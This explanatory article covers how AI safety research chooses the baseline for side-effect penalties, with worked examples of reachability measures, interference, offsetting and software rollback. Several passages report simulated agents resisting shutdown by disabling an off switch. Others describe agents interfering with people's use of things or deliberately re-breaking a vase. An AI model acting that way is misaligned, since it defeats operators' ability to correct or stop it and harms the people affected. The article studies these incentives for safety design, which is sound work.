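# Choosing the baseline for measuring irreversibility and lost options

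## What a baseline is and why a measure of lost options needs one

In AI safety research, a baseline is the state of the world, or the course of events, against which an agent's effects are measured. Baselines matter most in work on side effects, which are changes an agent makes that its task did not require. A common way to discourage side effects is to reduce the agent's reward whenever its actions close off options. An option counts as lost only in comparison with a situation in which it was open, and several situations could serve as that baseline.

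Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the problem with two household tasks. In one, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and it will break a vase if it takes the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Each agent, if it follows its reward alone, does something irreversible. A designer wants an agent that breaks the eggs but walks round the vase, which takes only a little longer.

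*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that might knock over a vase while moving a box. A designer can penalize the robot for knocking over the vase, but only after thinking of the vase, and the same is true of everything else in the room. The paper suggests a general penalty on changing the environment, so that the agent would prefer undisruptive ways of doing its job. A flat ban on irreversible acts would also be general, but under it an agent could never break eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward.

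Penalising lost options makes particular sense for an agent whose reward may be wrong. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe reward design as a game with several rounds, in which the designers write a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct the reward before the agent acts again. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place in an early round, it does little harm because the designers can redirect it. But if it wrecks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late, because many of the tasks they might want it to do need that machine. The agent does not know which reward is right, but by staying able to pursue a wide range of rewards, it will often stay able to pursue the right one.

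Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reach a similar conclusion from the idea that the agent will have other tasks to do in the same place. If it breaks the vase today, it cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. It follows, as Krakovna said in an interview on the podcast AXRP, that the broken vase would not matter in a room that nobody would ever use again.

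This approach relies on an empirical guess that the ability to pursue arbitrary goals rises and falls with the ability to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues support it with everyday cases (someone out hiking cannot get to the airport as quickly) and with small simulated worlds, where five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage damage. This link does not always hold. Krakovna recalled Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the water is special in some way, and a bare count of lost states would miss that difference. She thinks a measure with no information about human preferences probably cannot be useful, and that those preferences could be included as weights on the options.

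### The penalised reward

The formal work uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts one time step at a time. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including the vase. At each step the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step and looks for the policy with the highest total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. One available action is a no-op, which means doing nothing for one step.

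Krakovna and colleagues put the penalty into the reward itself. At time step t the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β·d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})

Here s_t is the current state, a_t is the action the agent takes in it, and r(s_t, a_t) is the task reward. The action leads to the state s_{t+1}, and s'_{t+1} is the baseline for that same moment. The deviation measure d turns the difference between these two states into a number, and β is the penalty per unit of deviation, in units of task reward.

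An invented example shows how β can make an agent spare the vase but still break the eggs. Suppose that breaking either gives a deviation of 0.5, which is multiplied by β and subtracted from the reward once. Suppose also that the detour round the vase reduces the reward by 0.1 and that the omelette adds 10. With β at 1, walking through the vase gains 0.1 but incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the agent takes the detour. Breaking the eggs incurs the same penalty but gains 10, so the agent cooks. Any β between 0.2 and 20 gives the same behaviour. However, the formula does not distinguish side effects from intended effects, so the agent would break the vase if the short cut gained it enough reward.

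Turner and colleagues, who write λ instead of β, say the weight can be loosely read as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give a more practical rule, which is to choose the highest weight that still lets the agent finish its task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that a formula of this general shape covers most proposals in the literature. The designer has to choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the scale separately.

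### Deviation measures

Most deviation measures start from reachability, a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

N is the number of steps that the policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and max_π is the maximum over policies. The discount factor γ_r is at most 1. When it is below 1, states that take longer to reach have lower reachability. At 0.9, for example, a state three certain steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. When γ_r equals 1, reachability is undiscounted and is the highest probability of ever arriving, which in a world without chance is 1 or 0. Every state has a reachability of 1 from itself. Discounting matters for damage that someone can repair. If the agent could mend the vase, breaking it would lower the reachability of the unbroken state only with discounting,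 because mending takes time.

The simplest measure is unreachability, which is how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline:

d_UR(s_t; s'_t) = 1 − R(s_t; s'_t)

The weakness of this measure is that the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 after a single irreversible action, because the agent can no longer reach the baseline. Further damage doesn't increase it, so an agent that has broken one vase gets the same penalty as an agent that has broken a hundred.

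Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in its place, looks at every state the agent might want to get to. It is the average fall in how reachable all states are, compared with the baseline:

d_RR(s_t; s'_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s'_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of them. The 2018 paper uses the example of a room with two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With the intact room as the baseline and undiscounted reachability, the penalty for breaking the first vase is 1/2, because the agent can no longer reach two of the four states, the one with both vases intact and the one with only the second broken. If it breaks the second vase as well, it loses three states and the penalty rises to 3/4, whereas unreachability would give 1 in both cases. The paper also computes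 the penalty for breaking only the first vase against a baseline in which only the second is broken. The agent is in the same state as before, but the penalty falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

Attainable utility, the measure of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need not contain the right one. For each reward function r in the set, V_r(s) is the highest discounted total of r that the agent could collect starting from state s. In the notation of the 2018 paper,

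d_AU(s_t; s'_t) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σ_r |V_r(s'_t) − V_r(s_t)|

Turner and colleagues first defined the attainable utility penalty in terms of actions. For each auxiliary goal, they compare the total reward the agent could collect if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible with the total it could collect if it began with a no-op instead. They add up the absolute differences and divide by the sum of the no-op totals, so that the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards cancels out. This version has a built-in baseline, the no-op.

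*Low impact agency*, a 2023 review, follows Krakovna and colleagues in treating relative reachability and attainable utility as one kind of penalty, a weighted sum of differences in value between the baseline and the current state. If each state has its own reward function, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, attainable utility measures roughly the same thing as relative reachability.

The two measures also treat gains differently. The max(…, 0) in relative reachability ignores every state that has become easier to reach, which makes it a truncated penalty that counts only lost options. The vertical bars in attainable utility make it an absolute penalty, which counts gained options as well. Either treatment can be used with either measure. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with the case of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down unless it acts. Compared with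 being off, an agent that hides and stays on has gained many options, and only an absolute penalty would penalize that gain. As the 2018 paper points out, however, an absolute penalty can also get in the way of desirable change.

### What the baseline is for

All of these formulas need a baseline state s'_t, and researchers usually choose one of three. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent was deployed. The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since deployment. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had acted as it did until its last step and then done nothing.

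A candle shows how much hangs on the choice. It has four states (tall, medium, short and burnt out), and the agent can put it out at any height, but nobody can make it taller. At the start it is tall and burning in a draught. The agent shuts the window, and one time step later the candle is medium. Had the agent done nothing, the candle would by now be short. (With only one step gone, the two inaction baselines coincide.) These are the undiscounted reachabilities:

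| State to reach | From the start (tall) | From the current state (medium) | From the inaction outcome (short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Burnt out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has lost one state in four, the tall candle, relative to the starting state, so truncated relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.25. It has lost nothing relative to the inaction outcome, because everything reachable from the short candle is also reachable from the medium one, so the penalty is 0. The action, the result and the formula are the same in both calculations, so the baseline alone determines whether the agent counts as having lost any options. An absolute penalty measured against inaction would also be 0.25, but because the agent kept the medium candle available when it would otherwise have gone.

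With the starting state as the baseline, an idle agent would end up with the short candle and a penalty of 0.5. Shutting the window halves that penalty, so the agent has a reason to do it even if someone lit the candle in order to burn it down. Researchers call this kind of meddling interference, and preventing it is the main reason for comparing with inaction at all. Krakovna gave the example of a person eating a sandwich on AXRP. Once the sandwich is eaten, every state that contains it is unreachable, so an agent whose reward simply counts reachable states has a reason to take the sandwich away. An inaction baseline doesn't count that loss, because the person would also eat the sandwich if the agent did nothing.

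The idea of comparing with a world without the agent goes back to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017). The paper starts from the need for "a baseline for comparison" and chooses the world in which nobody ever successfully turns the AI on. It informally defines an AI as low impact if the world with the AI running is not too different from that baseline.

The baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), makes this distinction in reply to a reader who asked whether an impact measure should also put a value on the baseline, since the default is sometimes fine and sometimes the death of a pedestrian. She explains that the baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen would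 usually require human judgements about each particular environment, which impact measures try to do without. If the agent is not deployed and someone dies, that death is not part of the agent's impact.

Other authors use the baseline to judge what is safe or harmful. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should represent a safe policy, one under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a baseline value, which is the value, by human preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and treats anything below it as harmful. The paper distinguishes this from the baseline in the side-effects literature, which is a reference point for measuring impact. Krakovna's reading fits the penalty formulas better, since d has no term for whether the default was good. Under that reading, however,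 an agent receives no penalty for standing by while the default leads to a bad outcome, so any reason to step in has to come from the task reward.

An agent can represent a baseline only in its world model, the internal representation it uses to predict what its surroundings will do. The model has an ontology, which is the set of objects, states and changes it recognises. If that ontology has no category for candles, the agent can't record a tall candle as the baseline or count its loss. Lindner and colleagues observe that an advanced system might also benefit from changing its own feature representation to predict better, and that its designers would then have no control over how finely it describes the world.

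## Using the starting state as the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s_0. In the penalty formula, this means s'_t = s_0 at every time step t. The designer only has to record this state once, whereas both inaction baselines require predicting what the world would have been like without the agent.

### Origins in safe exploration

The idea comes from research on safe exploration, which studies agents that learn by trying things out. Some of the things a robot tries will break it or leave it stuck. The exploration algorithms with the strongest guarantees ruled out this problem by assuming ergodicity, the property that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly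 can't recover and try again.

Their alternative is to explore only in ways that keep the start within reach. They call the start the home state, s_0. The agent explores with an outbound policy π_o until someone recalls it at a random time T, and then tries to get home with a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is some return policy for which

E_β E_{s_0,π_o} [ E_{S_T,π_r} [B_{s_0}] ] ≥ δ

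S_T is the agent's state at the time of the recall. B_{s_0} is 1 if the agent gets back to the home state and 0 otherwise, so the inner expectation is the probability of getting home from S_T. The middle expectation averages over the states the agent might be in when it is recalled. E_β averages over the agent's belief β about how the world works, which the agent is still learning. The user chooses the safety level δ. For the helicopter, a δ of 0.98 means a 98% chance of landing safely whenever the experiment ends.

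A single return policy has to work in every case the agent thinks possible. If the agent knows that one of two roads leads home but not which one, setting out is unsafe even though a way back certainly exists.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and without the safety condition it soon got stuck in a crater. With the condition and δ at 0.98, it removed more than twice as much uncertainty from its map of the terrain as it did without the condition. With δ at 0.70, it removed about eleven times as much. In this experiment a state was just a location, so a rover that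 had crushed something on the way would still have counted as home.

A later paper, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), describes an agent that starts with a set of points known to be safe and explores cautiously outwards from there. The agent assumes those first points are safe, so someone has to confirm that they are.

### How a reset policy judges an action

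Robots usually learn a task over many attempts, and after each one a person puts everything back. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train the robot to do this itself. The robot learns a forward policy that attempts the task together with a reset policy that returns it to the start. The reset policy earns a high reward in states typical of the start of an attempt, such as standing upright for a walking robot.

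The reset policy also serves as a check on the forward policy. It comes with a function Q_reset(s, a), which estimates the total reset reward the agent would collect if it took action a in state s and then tried to go back. When the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this number is simply the probability that the reset will succeed. Each attempt then goes as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
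2. Before acting, the agent computes Q_reset(s, a) and compares it with a threshold, Q_min.
3. If the value is below the threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an early abort.
4. Otherwise the agent carries out the action, and the forward policy learns from the result.
5. When the attempt ends, the reset policy tries to get back to the start and learns from how that went.
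6. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the environment by hand.

As the reset policy gets better, more actions pass the test, and the agent can go further from the start. Estimates for unfamiliar states are unreliable, so the agent normally keeps twenty versions of Q_reset with different random starting values. In the most cautious setting, it aborts if any version's estimate falls below the threshold.

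In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% and did not slow learning. A simulated arm pushing a puck reached the usual reward with half the manual resets, and a simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. All the tests were in simulation, where the program can check directly whether the agent is back at the start. A real robot would have to work this out from noisy sensors, and a reset would count as successful even if it left damage the sensors missed.

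Eysenbach and colleagues name two other limits. The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state, or one like it, and needed a manual reset. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach. Using unreachability as a deviation measure has this second weakness too.

### Interference

The starting-state baseline works well when the agent is the only source of change. Doing nothing would then leave the environment as it was, so the agent must have caused any difference from the starting state.

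Most environments change even when the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose moving hands count as a deviation from the starting state. Penalizing the agent for that is merely pointless if it can't affect the clock, but becomes a problem if it can. Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld to show this, modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to get to a goal square. It can go round the belt or step onto the dish's square, which knocks the dish off, and both routes take the same number of steps. A designer would want the agent to go round and leave the sushi for the customer.

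A simplified version with four states shows why the agent takes the dish. The dish can be at its starting place on the belt, further along the belt, off the belt, or eaten. Suppose that the agent can push the dish off and later put it back further along, and that the belt never runs backwards. These are the undiscounted reachabilities:

| State to reach | From the start | With the dish off the belt | After the customer has eaten |
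|---|---|---|---|
| Dish at its starting place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dish further along | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dish off the belt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dish eaten | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the starting state as the baseline, truncated relative reachability gives a penalty of 3/4 if the agent lets the customer eat and 1/4 if it takes the dish away. Both actions earn the same task reward, so any positive penalty weight β makes the agent take the dish. In the experiments, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the dish.

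Because the baseline s_0 is fixed, d(s_t; s_0) depends only on the current state of the world, not on who or what brought it about. The agent can therefore lower its penalty just as well by stopping other people from using things up as by not using them up itself.

Plain unreachability doesn't cause interference in this restaurant, but only by accident. The belt carries the dish away from its starting place whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always unreachable. The penalty is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

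Krakovna and colleagues also built a version with a vase on the belt, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to take the vase off, and with the starting-state baseline it does so and leaves the vase in safety. The vase and the sushi are the same case under the formula, since the belt will soon destroy either one, but people want the vase kept and the sushi eaten. As Turner and colleagues put it, each baseline carries an assumption about how the world comes to suit the correct objective, and here the assumption is that it was already arranged that way at the start. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, drop the starting-state baseline from their review at this point because the stagnation it leads to doesn't seem desirable in the real world.

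### Which moment counts as the start

In reinforcement learning the starting state is usually obvious, because training is divided into episodes that each have a first state. A household robot that runs for ten years has no episodes, so its starting state might be taken from the day its owners first switched it on, from this morning, or from the beginning of its current task. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this difficulty in an online discussion of the inaction baseline, which also needs a starting point. He thought the field would probably stop relying on episodes eventually.

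An old starting state makes interference worse, because everything that anyone has eaten, worn out or thrown away since then counts as a loss. A recent one avoids this, but it also hides damage the agent has already done. If the robot breaks a vase on Monday and records a new baseline on Tuesday, Tuesday's penalty is zero because the new baseline includes the broken vase.

Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm resets the home state to the agent's current state each time the agent plans its next step, so the guarantee covers only the return to the latest home state. At a safety level of 1, these return routes join into a route back to the original start. Below 1, each new plan can add a little more risk, and the constraint does not limit the total.

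Applying the same idea to a penalty gives the previous-state baseline, s'_{t+1} = s_t. Shah has argued that this is the natural baseline for impact as people feel it. He says a person finds news impactful when it makes them expect a better or worse future than they did just before, so someone who knew exactly what was going to happen would never feel an impact.

One reply to Shah used the example of a crowded bus, where one stranger steps on a passenger's foot and another steals their wallet. Compared with the moment before the ride, the total impact includes both the sore foot and the lost wallet. To find the first stranger's impact alone, we have to compare with a ride on which that stranger did nothing and the thief still took the wallet. A penalty is supposed to cover what the agent caused, so the previous state is the wrong baseline. An agent penalised for total impact would have a reason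 to stop the customer from eating the sushi, just as it does with the starting state. Shah did not really dispute this. He was describing what people would call impactful, and said he had no strong view on which baseline would be best for preventing catastrophes.

The previous state still has some appeal as a baseline for penalties because it also counts the effects of inaction. In a discussion of a self-driving car that must brake to avoid a pedestrian, one participant suggested comparing both possible outcomes with the current state, which would make the pedestrian's death a much larger change than the braking. Alex Turner, first author of *Conservative Agency*, replied that he liked this baseline a lot and often came back to it, but that it gives an agent strong reasons to avoid being shut down.

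A numerical example illustrates his objection. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary goal that pays 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, running forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250, and being off is worth 0. Suppose the agent is running and could disable its off switch, so its current state is worth 250 for this goal. If it lets its operators shut it down, the value drops to 0, a deviation of 250. If it disables the switch, the value stays at 250 and this goal adds nothing to the penalty. Truncating the penalty doesn't help, because being shut down is a loss of options.

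The starting state has the same flaw in principle, since the agent was running then too. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the starting-state baseline did not disable an off switch, and they say this was probably because disabling it was irreversible. But shutdown ended the episode, so an agent that allowed it could receive no further penalties.

### Snapshots and rollback in software agents

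When an agent works on a computer, a program can often save a copy of the computer's state and restore it later. Several systems from 2026 do this for agents in which a large language model chooses actions such as editing files, running commands and calling online services. These systems use the saved state to repair damage, whereas a side-effect penalty uses it to discourage damage in advance.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint each time the language model makes a decision. The checkpoint holds the text the model is working from and the files in the agent's workspace. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint, and the system restores the text and files and adds a summary of what went wrong. In tests on 82 engineering tasks with two models, agents succeeded more often when they returned to a chosen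 checkpoint than when they carried on from the current state or went back to the very beginning with notes on the failed attempts. So these agents do better when they can choose among many earlier states than when they can return only to the one fixed at deployment.

A snapshot saves only what is inside a chosen boundary. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confines the agent's commands to a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine, and saves the files and running processes inside it. For changes elsewhere, the system records a compensating action, a step that reverses an earlier one. Before the agent overwrites a row in a remote database, for example, the system keeps the old values so that it can write them back. Without this, rolling back could leave a local report that no longer matches the database it describes. Together, these measures added 1% to 3% to the completion time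 of system and database administration tasks.

*Belayer* (2026), a system for training such agents, takes a stricter approach. Its sandbox prevents the agent from changing anything outside it, so only the files and running software need to be restored. The starting-state baseline works here because the environment is closed and the agent is the only source of change.

Most useful agents have to act on things outside their own environment. AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to external services, and *ACRFence* (2026) makes the same point about restoring checkpoints in general. Tools such as LangGraph, Cursor and Claude Code let operators rewind an agent to an earlier checkpoint, but this does not return money the agent has transferred or restore customer data it has deleted. Rewinding can add to the damage, because the agent may repeat what it did. *ACRFence* lists a reported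 fault in the agent framework CrewAI in which a group of agents ran twice and sent its emails again. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), distinguishes between undoing a stored fact, a half-finished task and an effect on the outside world, and finds that the last is the rarest. In the vast majority of the systems it covers, an agent that takes an irreversible action because of a bad record has no way back to a state known to be good.

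Since rollback has these gaps, it helps to know before an action whether anyone could undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions available to software agents into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state, provided no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
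| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that gives an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone |

Like a reset policy, the system checks an action before it is taken, but it uses a declared label instead of a learned estimate. If it doesn't recognise an action, it assigns R4. The labels are rough. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them for 536 tools with AI assistance. When one of them re-rated a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels.

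Sending a message to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards, because the recipients may already have read it. Restoring a backup recovers the sender's files but doesn't undo what the recipients learned.

Their experiments also revealed a new form of interference. In some tests, a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it, and the system then restored the copy saved before the agent's change, which erased the colleague's work every time. Similarly, deleting a table that the agent had created returned a database to its original state but destroyed a row that someone else had since added to the table. Merging the changes saved the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged.

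Rollback therefore restores only what the snapshot recorded, and it is useful only if the system can still read the snapshot and the recorded state is worth going back to. Nobody else can have changed the same files since, or restoring them will destroy that person's work. The agent must also have sent nothing to the outside world since the snapshot. If it sent an email, rolling back removes its record of the email, but the email stays in the recipient's inbox.

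## Using the outcome if the agent had never acted

The initial inaction baseline compares the agent's effects with a world in which it had done nothing since deployment. In the penalty formula, s'_t = s_t^(0), where the number in brackets is the time step at which the agent stops acting. Unlike the starting state, this baseline changes over time. If the belt would have brought the sushi to the customer by step 6, the baseline contains a dish of sushi up to step 5 and an empty plate from step 6 on.

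### Simulating the world without the agent

Nobody can observe this state, because the agent did act, so a program has to simulate it. Let I(s) be the state that follows s when the agent does nothing for one step. Then

s_t^(0) = I(I(…I(s_0)…)), with I applied t times

The program tracks two states, the real one and a reference state, which are identical at deployment. At every step, the agent acts in the real world, the program applies I to the reference state, and the penalty compares the two states.

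The difficult part is knowing I. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the gridworlds in 2018 but estimated I from the agent's experience in 2020. Whenever the agent took a no-op, the program recorded what happened next, and it assumed that nothing would change in states where the agent had never tried one. This worked about as well as the exact model in their small worlds. In a larger world, however, the reference state would stop changing once it reached a state without a recorded no-op, and the baseline would in effect be fixed from then on.

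Lindner and colleagues note that an agent can affect its environment just by being there, so a string of no-ops is also slightly different from never deploying the agent.

### Other people's actions and reactions

This baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with things that would have happened anyway. In the four-state sushi restaurant, the customer eats the dish in the baseline, so the penalty is 0 if the agent lets that happen. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, truncated relative reachability also gives 0, because a dish off the belt leaves more options open than an eaten one. An absolute penalty gives 0.5 for the extra options. Taking the dish therefore never lowers the penalty. In the 2018 experiments, agents with this baseline left the sushi alone.

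In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They start by setting the task reward to zero. If some policy then earns more from the side-effects part of the reward than the default policy does, the agent has an interference incentive. Their side-effects reward pays the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some goal state. Suppose the agent needs n steps to reach a goal from its current state, and an imaginary reference agent needs n' steps to reach it from the baseline state. Whichever arrives first has to wait for the other, so the task is worth

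γ^max(n, n')

Since max(n, n') is never smaller than n', the agent can't get more than γ^n' for any task. It gets γ^n' by following the default policy, because then n equals n'. So no policy can get a higher total reward across all tasks and time steps than the default one. In a deterministic environment, this reward gives the same incentives as truncated relative reachability.

The paper also works out a two-state example without the reference agent. By default the world moves from the first state to the second and can't go back, but the agent can prevent the move. An agent rewarded only for its ability to complete future tasks will prevent it unless tasks that need the second state are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that need the first. When γ is 0.99, that threshold is 100 times.

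The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and should not break the vase itself in the others. But if the program averages over all possible baseline outcomes, the vase is intact in 90% of them. When the person is about to knock it over, an agent that lets this happen receives 90% of the full penalty for losing the vase, so it has a reason to step in. The program should instead compare against what would have happened on this occasion, with the same chance events. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues did not see how to do this outside simulated environments.

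People's reactions to the agent are a separate problem. Krakovna has pointed out that an agent with this baseline won't interfere with what others would have done anyway but will interfere with how they respond to the agent's actions. Suppose a robot buys eggs and its owner makes an omelette with them. If the robot had never acted, the eggs would still be whole in the shop, so the robot is penalized for the broken eggs even though the owner broke them. It can avoid this penalty by keeping the owner away from the eggs. An absolute penalty makes this worse, because the robot is also penalized when people use what it has done to open up new options.

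### Offsetting

The initial inaction baseline can also make an agent undo its own work. This is called offsetting, and Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it with the vase on the conveyor belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, each episode lasts 20 steps, and moving costs nothing. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and leave it there. Instead, the following happens:

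1. The agent takes the vase off the belt and collects the 50.
2. In the baseline the vase stays on the belt, reaches the end and breaks.
3. From then on the agent gets a penalty at every step, because its vase is whole and the baseline vase is broken.
4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. The world now matches the baseline, so the penalties stop, and the agent keeps its reward.

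Whether step 4 is worthwhile depends on the deviation measure. A simplified version has three states, with the vase on the belt, off the belt or broken. Suppose that once the vase is off the belt, it takes three steps to break it, one to put it back and two for the belt to carry it to the end. These are the reachabilities once the baseline vase has broken:

| State to reach | From the baseline (broken) | From the current state (off the belt), undiscounted | From the current state, discounted at 0.9 |
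|---|---|---|---|
| On the belt | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Off the belt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Relative reachability then gives the agent these penalties for every step on which the vase stays safe:

| | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | 0 | 0.67 |
| Discounted | 0.09 | 0.72 |

With a truncated, undiscounted penalty, the agent has lost nothing, since it could still break the vase. With discounting, it has lost a little, because a broken vase is now three steps away instead of zero. An absolute penalty also counts the two states that the agent kept available by saving the vase.

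Even the smallest of these penalties is enough to cause offsetting. If 15 steps remain, 0.09β per step adds up to about 1.4β. That is small next to the reward of 50, but the agent keeps the 50 either way and loses nothing by moving, so it puts the vase back.

The experiments largely matched this reasoning. With relative reachability, agents put the vase back whenever the penalty was discounted or absolute, and left it safe when the penalty was undiscounted and truncated. With plain unreachability, they put it back only when the penalty was discounted. The exception was attainable utility with discounting and truncation, where agents sometimes left the vase safe. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably because learning had not converged.

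In a world without chance, an undiscounted truncated penalty can never cause offsetting. If the agent can't reach a state now, it won't be able to reach it later either, so it can't regain a lost option. But without discounting, a robot could leave all the cupboards open and the chairs overturned at no penalty, as long as it was still able to tidy up.

Truncation also led agents with this baseline to disable the switch in the 2018 off-switch test, whether they used relative reachability or attainable utility, because a truncated penalty doesn't count the options an agent gains by staying on. Absolute penalties stopped agents from disabling the switch, but they also make an agent put the vase back.

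Offsetting is possible because the agent receives the penalty for a lasting change again at every step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which describes an agent that imagines the results of its actions before it acts, uses the stepwise inaction baseline partly to avoid this repeated penalty.

Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to how designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards the event that marks the task as done, such as taking the vase off the belt, but the reason for doing the task is its consequences, such as the vase staying whole. In all but simple tasks, the designer can't assign a reward to every consequence, so most have a reward of zero. The agent is still penalized for them as deviations from the baseline, and no reward offsets the penalty.

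Offsetting can do more harm the longer the agent waits. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent has a reason to reverse what it did long ago, regardless of the harm this may cause, and that other people may by then have made decisions based on the change. If a robot built a footbridge ten years ago and a school has since opened on the far side, the baseline still has no footbridge, so the robot has a reason to remove it.

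### When undoing an action is the right thing to do

Some offsetting is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. The agent can prevent this by closing the door, which undoes its own earlier action.

Under the initial inaction baseline, an agent that has opened the door has a reason to close it. If the agent had never acted, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would be intact, so the agent's penalty goes up if it walks off and the wind breaks the vase. Closing the door first takes one extra step and saves the vase. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent has no such reason once the door is open, so the 2020 paper recommends running the default policy from the beginning of the episode.

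In both examples the agent reverses something it did, which brings the world closer to the baseline. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, and a draught in the house is not part of the task, but saving the vase is the purpose of the belt task. The penalty formula doesn't distinguish means from ends, so the designer has to supply that information in some other way.

### Rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done

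In 2020, Krakovna proposed, both in the paper and in her post as Vika, putting this information in the task reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step on which the vase is intact and 0 otherwise, instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt. If it puts the vase back, it loses these per-step rewards. With the per-step penalties in the example above, the agent keeps the vase safe as long as β is below about 11 for the discounted truncated penalty, or about 1.4 for the discounted absolute one.

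She argues that this is reasonable to ask of a designer. A reward function can't list every side effect, but it should specify what the agent should do, and that includes the effects that make up the task. The designer already relies on the reward to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalties for other damage, since states in which the task is done can still have bad side effects. If each step brings a reward of 1 for an intact vase and a penalty of only 0.1 for having saved it, the agent can accept up to 0.9 per step in further penalties to keep the vase safe. It might wreck the conveyor belt, for example.

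They also point out that many tasks have no final state in which the work is done. A robot that sorts letters all day, for example, gets its reward gradually. A designer could reward it at every step for every letter still in the right tray, but the reward per step would grow with each letter sorted, and so would the damage the robot would accept to protect that reward.

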